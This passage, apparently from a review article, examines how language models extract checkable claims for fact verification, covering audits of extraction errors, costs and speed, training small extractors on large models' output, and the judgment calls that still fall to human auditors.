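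The comparison also favoured human-written units, because the human scores were based on those same units and the entailment model was trained on human-written units from an earlier dataset. The true gap may be smaller than the one in the table.

These results also weaken the evidence from the test by Chern and colleagues. Nawrath and colleagues matched each machine-made unit with its closest human unit by ROUGE-1. On RealSumm, GPT-4's units scored 0.69 and those from one of the older programs scored 0.68, although the raters clearly preferred GPT-4's. For the West Ham sentence, that older program produced the fragment "should made public" as one of its units. A high ROUGE-1 score therefore doesn't show that claims can be checked.

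### Reading the claims against the response

A direct audit avoids the problem of matching one list with another. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a study of how to detect likely errors without looking anything up. Two of the researchers then read 410 of the claims alongside the 15 responses they came from, with three responses each on people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

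| Fault | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misstates the response | 1 of 410 | 0.2% |
| The claim needs surrounding text to make sense | 13 of 410 | 3.2% |
| The extractor missed a claim | 3 | About 0.7% |

Finding one error in 410 claims is strong evidence that a prompted model can extract claims from encyclopedic text. The result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.4% if errors are independent, but the uncertainty is greater because claims from the same response tend to share its difficulties. The auditors were also checking their own system and may have missed small errors.

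The audit did not count opinions as faults. Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims in a later step, so the figures do not measure how well the extractor would follow a definition limited to verifiable statements. Conditions and advice are also rare in a list of facts about a mountain. The audits of SAFE's claims from long answers and of the *FActScore* prompt's claims from medical answers found far more faults, but they used different models, prompts and criteria, so the type of text explains only part of the difference. Even so, good results on biographies are weak evidence that a model can extract claims reliably from medical advice.

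### Small models trained on a large model's claims

In 2024, prompting was cheaper than paying people but still expensive at scale. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 extracting and checking the claims in 400 GPT-4o responses, or about $2.60 per response, compared with $4 for the same two steps on a human-checked biography. Responses in their experiments averaged about 40 sentences and the biographies about eight, so prompting cost roughly 6 cents per sentence and human work roughly 50 cents.

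Methods that prompt the model again for each claim cost more. Song and colleagues estimated that the instructions for SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. This estimate covers only the fixed text of the two prompts. It excludes the claims and responses inserted into them, and the steps that split the response, search for evidence and give a verdict. Processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes.

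To avoid these costs, Song and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on claims that GPT-4 had extracted. They collected 99,592 pairs of an input and its extracted claims, and used most of the pairs for training. The small model's claims were identical to GPT-4's in 43.7% of the 300 outputs compared. Two of the researchers judged the other 169 outputs and found GPT-4's slightly better, though they agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.43). The small model sometimes dropped short words that made a claim specific, left several facts in one claim, or extracted claims from text after the marked sentence.

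The trained model has no fee per response, but it is slow. Extracting claims from 400 responses took about four hours on one graphics processor, because the model handles one sentence at a time. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is faster because it uses one model to extract and verify claims together. The average time for these two steps fell from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds, and the time for searching fell from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds. The total fell from 104 to 23 seconds, a 4.5-fold speed-up. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speed-up, which may be an average of the speed-ups for individual responses. Searching for evidence on larger pieces of text also cut search fees by 39%.

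Combining the steps means the model reads the evidence before it lists the claims, so it could list a correct date from the evidence instead of the wrong one in the response. Extracting the claims separately makes this less likely.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small extractor in two stages. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 13,700 examples generated by Llama 3.1 405B, a model roughly 50 times its size. The larger model followed a four-step prompt: find the verifiable part of a sentence, make it self-contained, identify relations such as cause and time, and split it into claims. They then trained the small model further on biographies with known labels, giving it a higher reward when a checker reached the right verdict from its claims, when another model rated the claims' quality highly, and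 when the output had the right format.

The table gives the checker's F1 on six sets of texts, averaged over supported and unsupported texts.

| Extractor | Method | F1 | Claims per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | *FActScore* prompt | 65.5 | 22.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Trained on GPT-4's claims for VeriScore | 68.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four-step prompt | 69.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VeriScore prompt | 69.8 | 8.3 |
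| Llama 3.1 405B | Four-step prompt | 71.1 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four-step prompt and both stages of training | 71.8 | 8.1 |

The trained small model did slightly better than the large model used to train it, but the gain came entirely from the four sets of biographies, which came from the same collection as the training texts. On the other two sets, training lowered the small model's F1 by about one point compared with the four-step prompt alone. The result supports training a small extractor for a known kind of text, but it is weak evidence that such a model can replace a large one on other kinds of text.

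Training can also change the definition of a claim without anyone rewriting it. In one version, Magomere and colleagues left out the written examples and rewarded the model only for good formatting and for claims that led the checker to the right verdict. The model began to split sentences into fewer claims, from an average of 2.00 per biography sentence to 1.49. F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on the biographies but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on the answers from FELM, because the model had learned which claims suited one checker on one kind of text. Adding the written examples and the reward for quality prevented most of the loss on FELM.

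Three of the researchers also judged the extracted claims without knowing which method produced them. The small model scored higher than the 405B model on most of the five qualities they assessed, including clarity and completeness. Claims from the *FActScore* prompt were about as complete but overlapped so much that they scored close to zero for uniqueness.

### The work that remains for people

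The definition of a claim does not always settle borderline cases, so people still have to decide them. VeriScore's prompt extracted the claim that archaeologists unearthed Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon". Song and colleagues found this too vague to verify, since it gives neither the year nor the archaeologists' names. Another claim, that chemical reactions slow down as a battery discharges, could refer to the start of discharge, when the reactions speed up, or to the later stages, when they might slow. Someone has to decide whether the extractor should drop such a claim, keep it or choose a reading, much as one researcher settled the disputes among Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators. A model can apply that decision only if the prompt or its examples include it.

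People also have to choose the worked examples, which can influence a model more than the instructions do, and check them for mistakes like the one about deficits in Claimify's prompt. Training a small model on a large one's output repeats the effect of such a mistake across thousands of examples. People also decide which training data to keep. Song and colleagues discarded half of the examples in which GPT-4 had found no verifiable claim, which may make the small model more likely to find one.

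Models can help with audits, but agreement between two models does not show that either is right. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 89–92% of verdicts on claims, and Leith's two judges also agreed well on categories. Two models can still make the same kind of error, such as overlooking missing content, which Metropolitansky and Larson found that the model labelling coverage tended to do.

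A person should therefore audit a sample from each new domain, and do so again whenever the model or prompt changes. The auditor needs the whole responses as well as the extracted claims in order to find claims that the model missed. If the auditor finds no errors in 300 independent claims, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Reading that many would take about two hours at the pace at which Liu and colleagues wrote their units.
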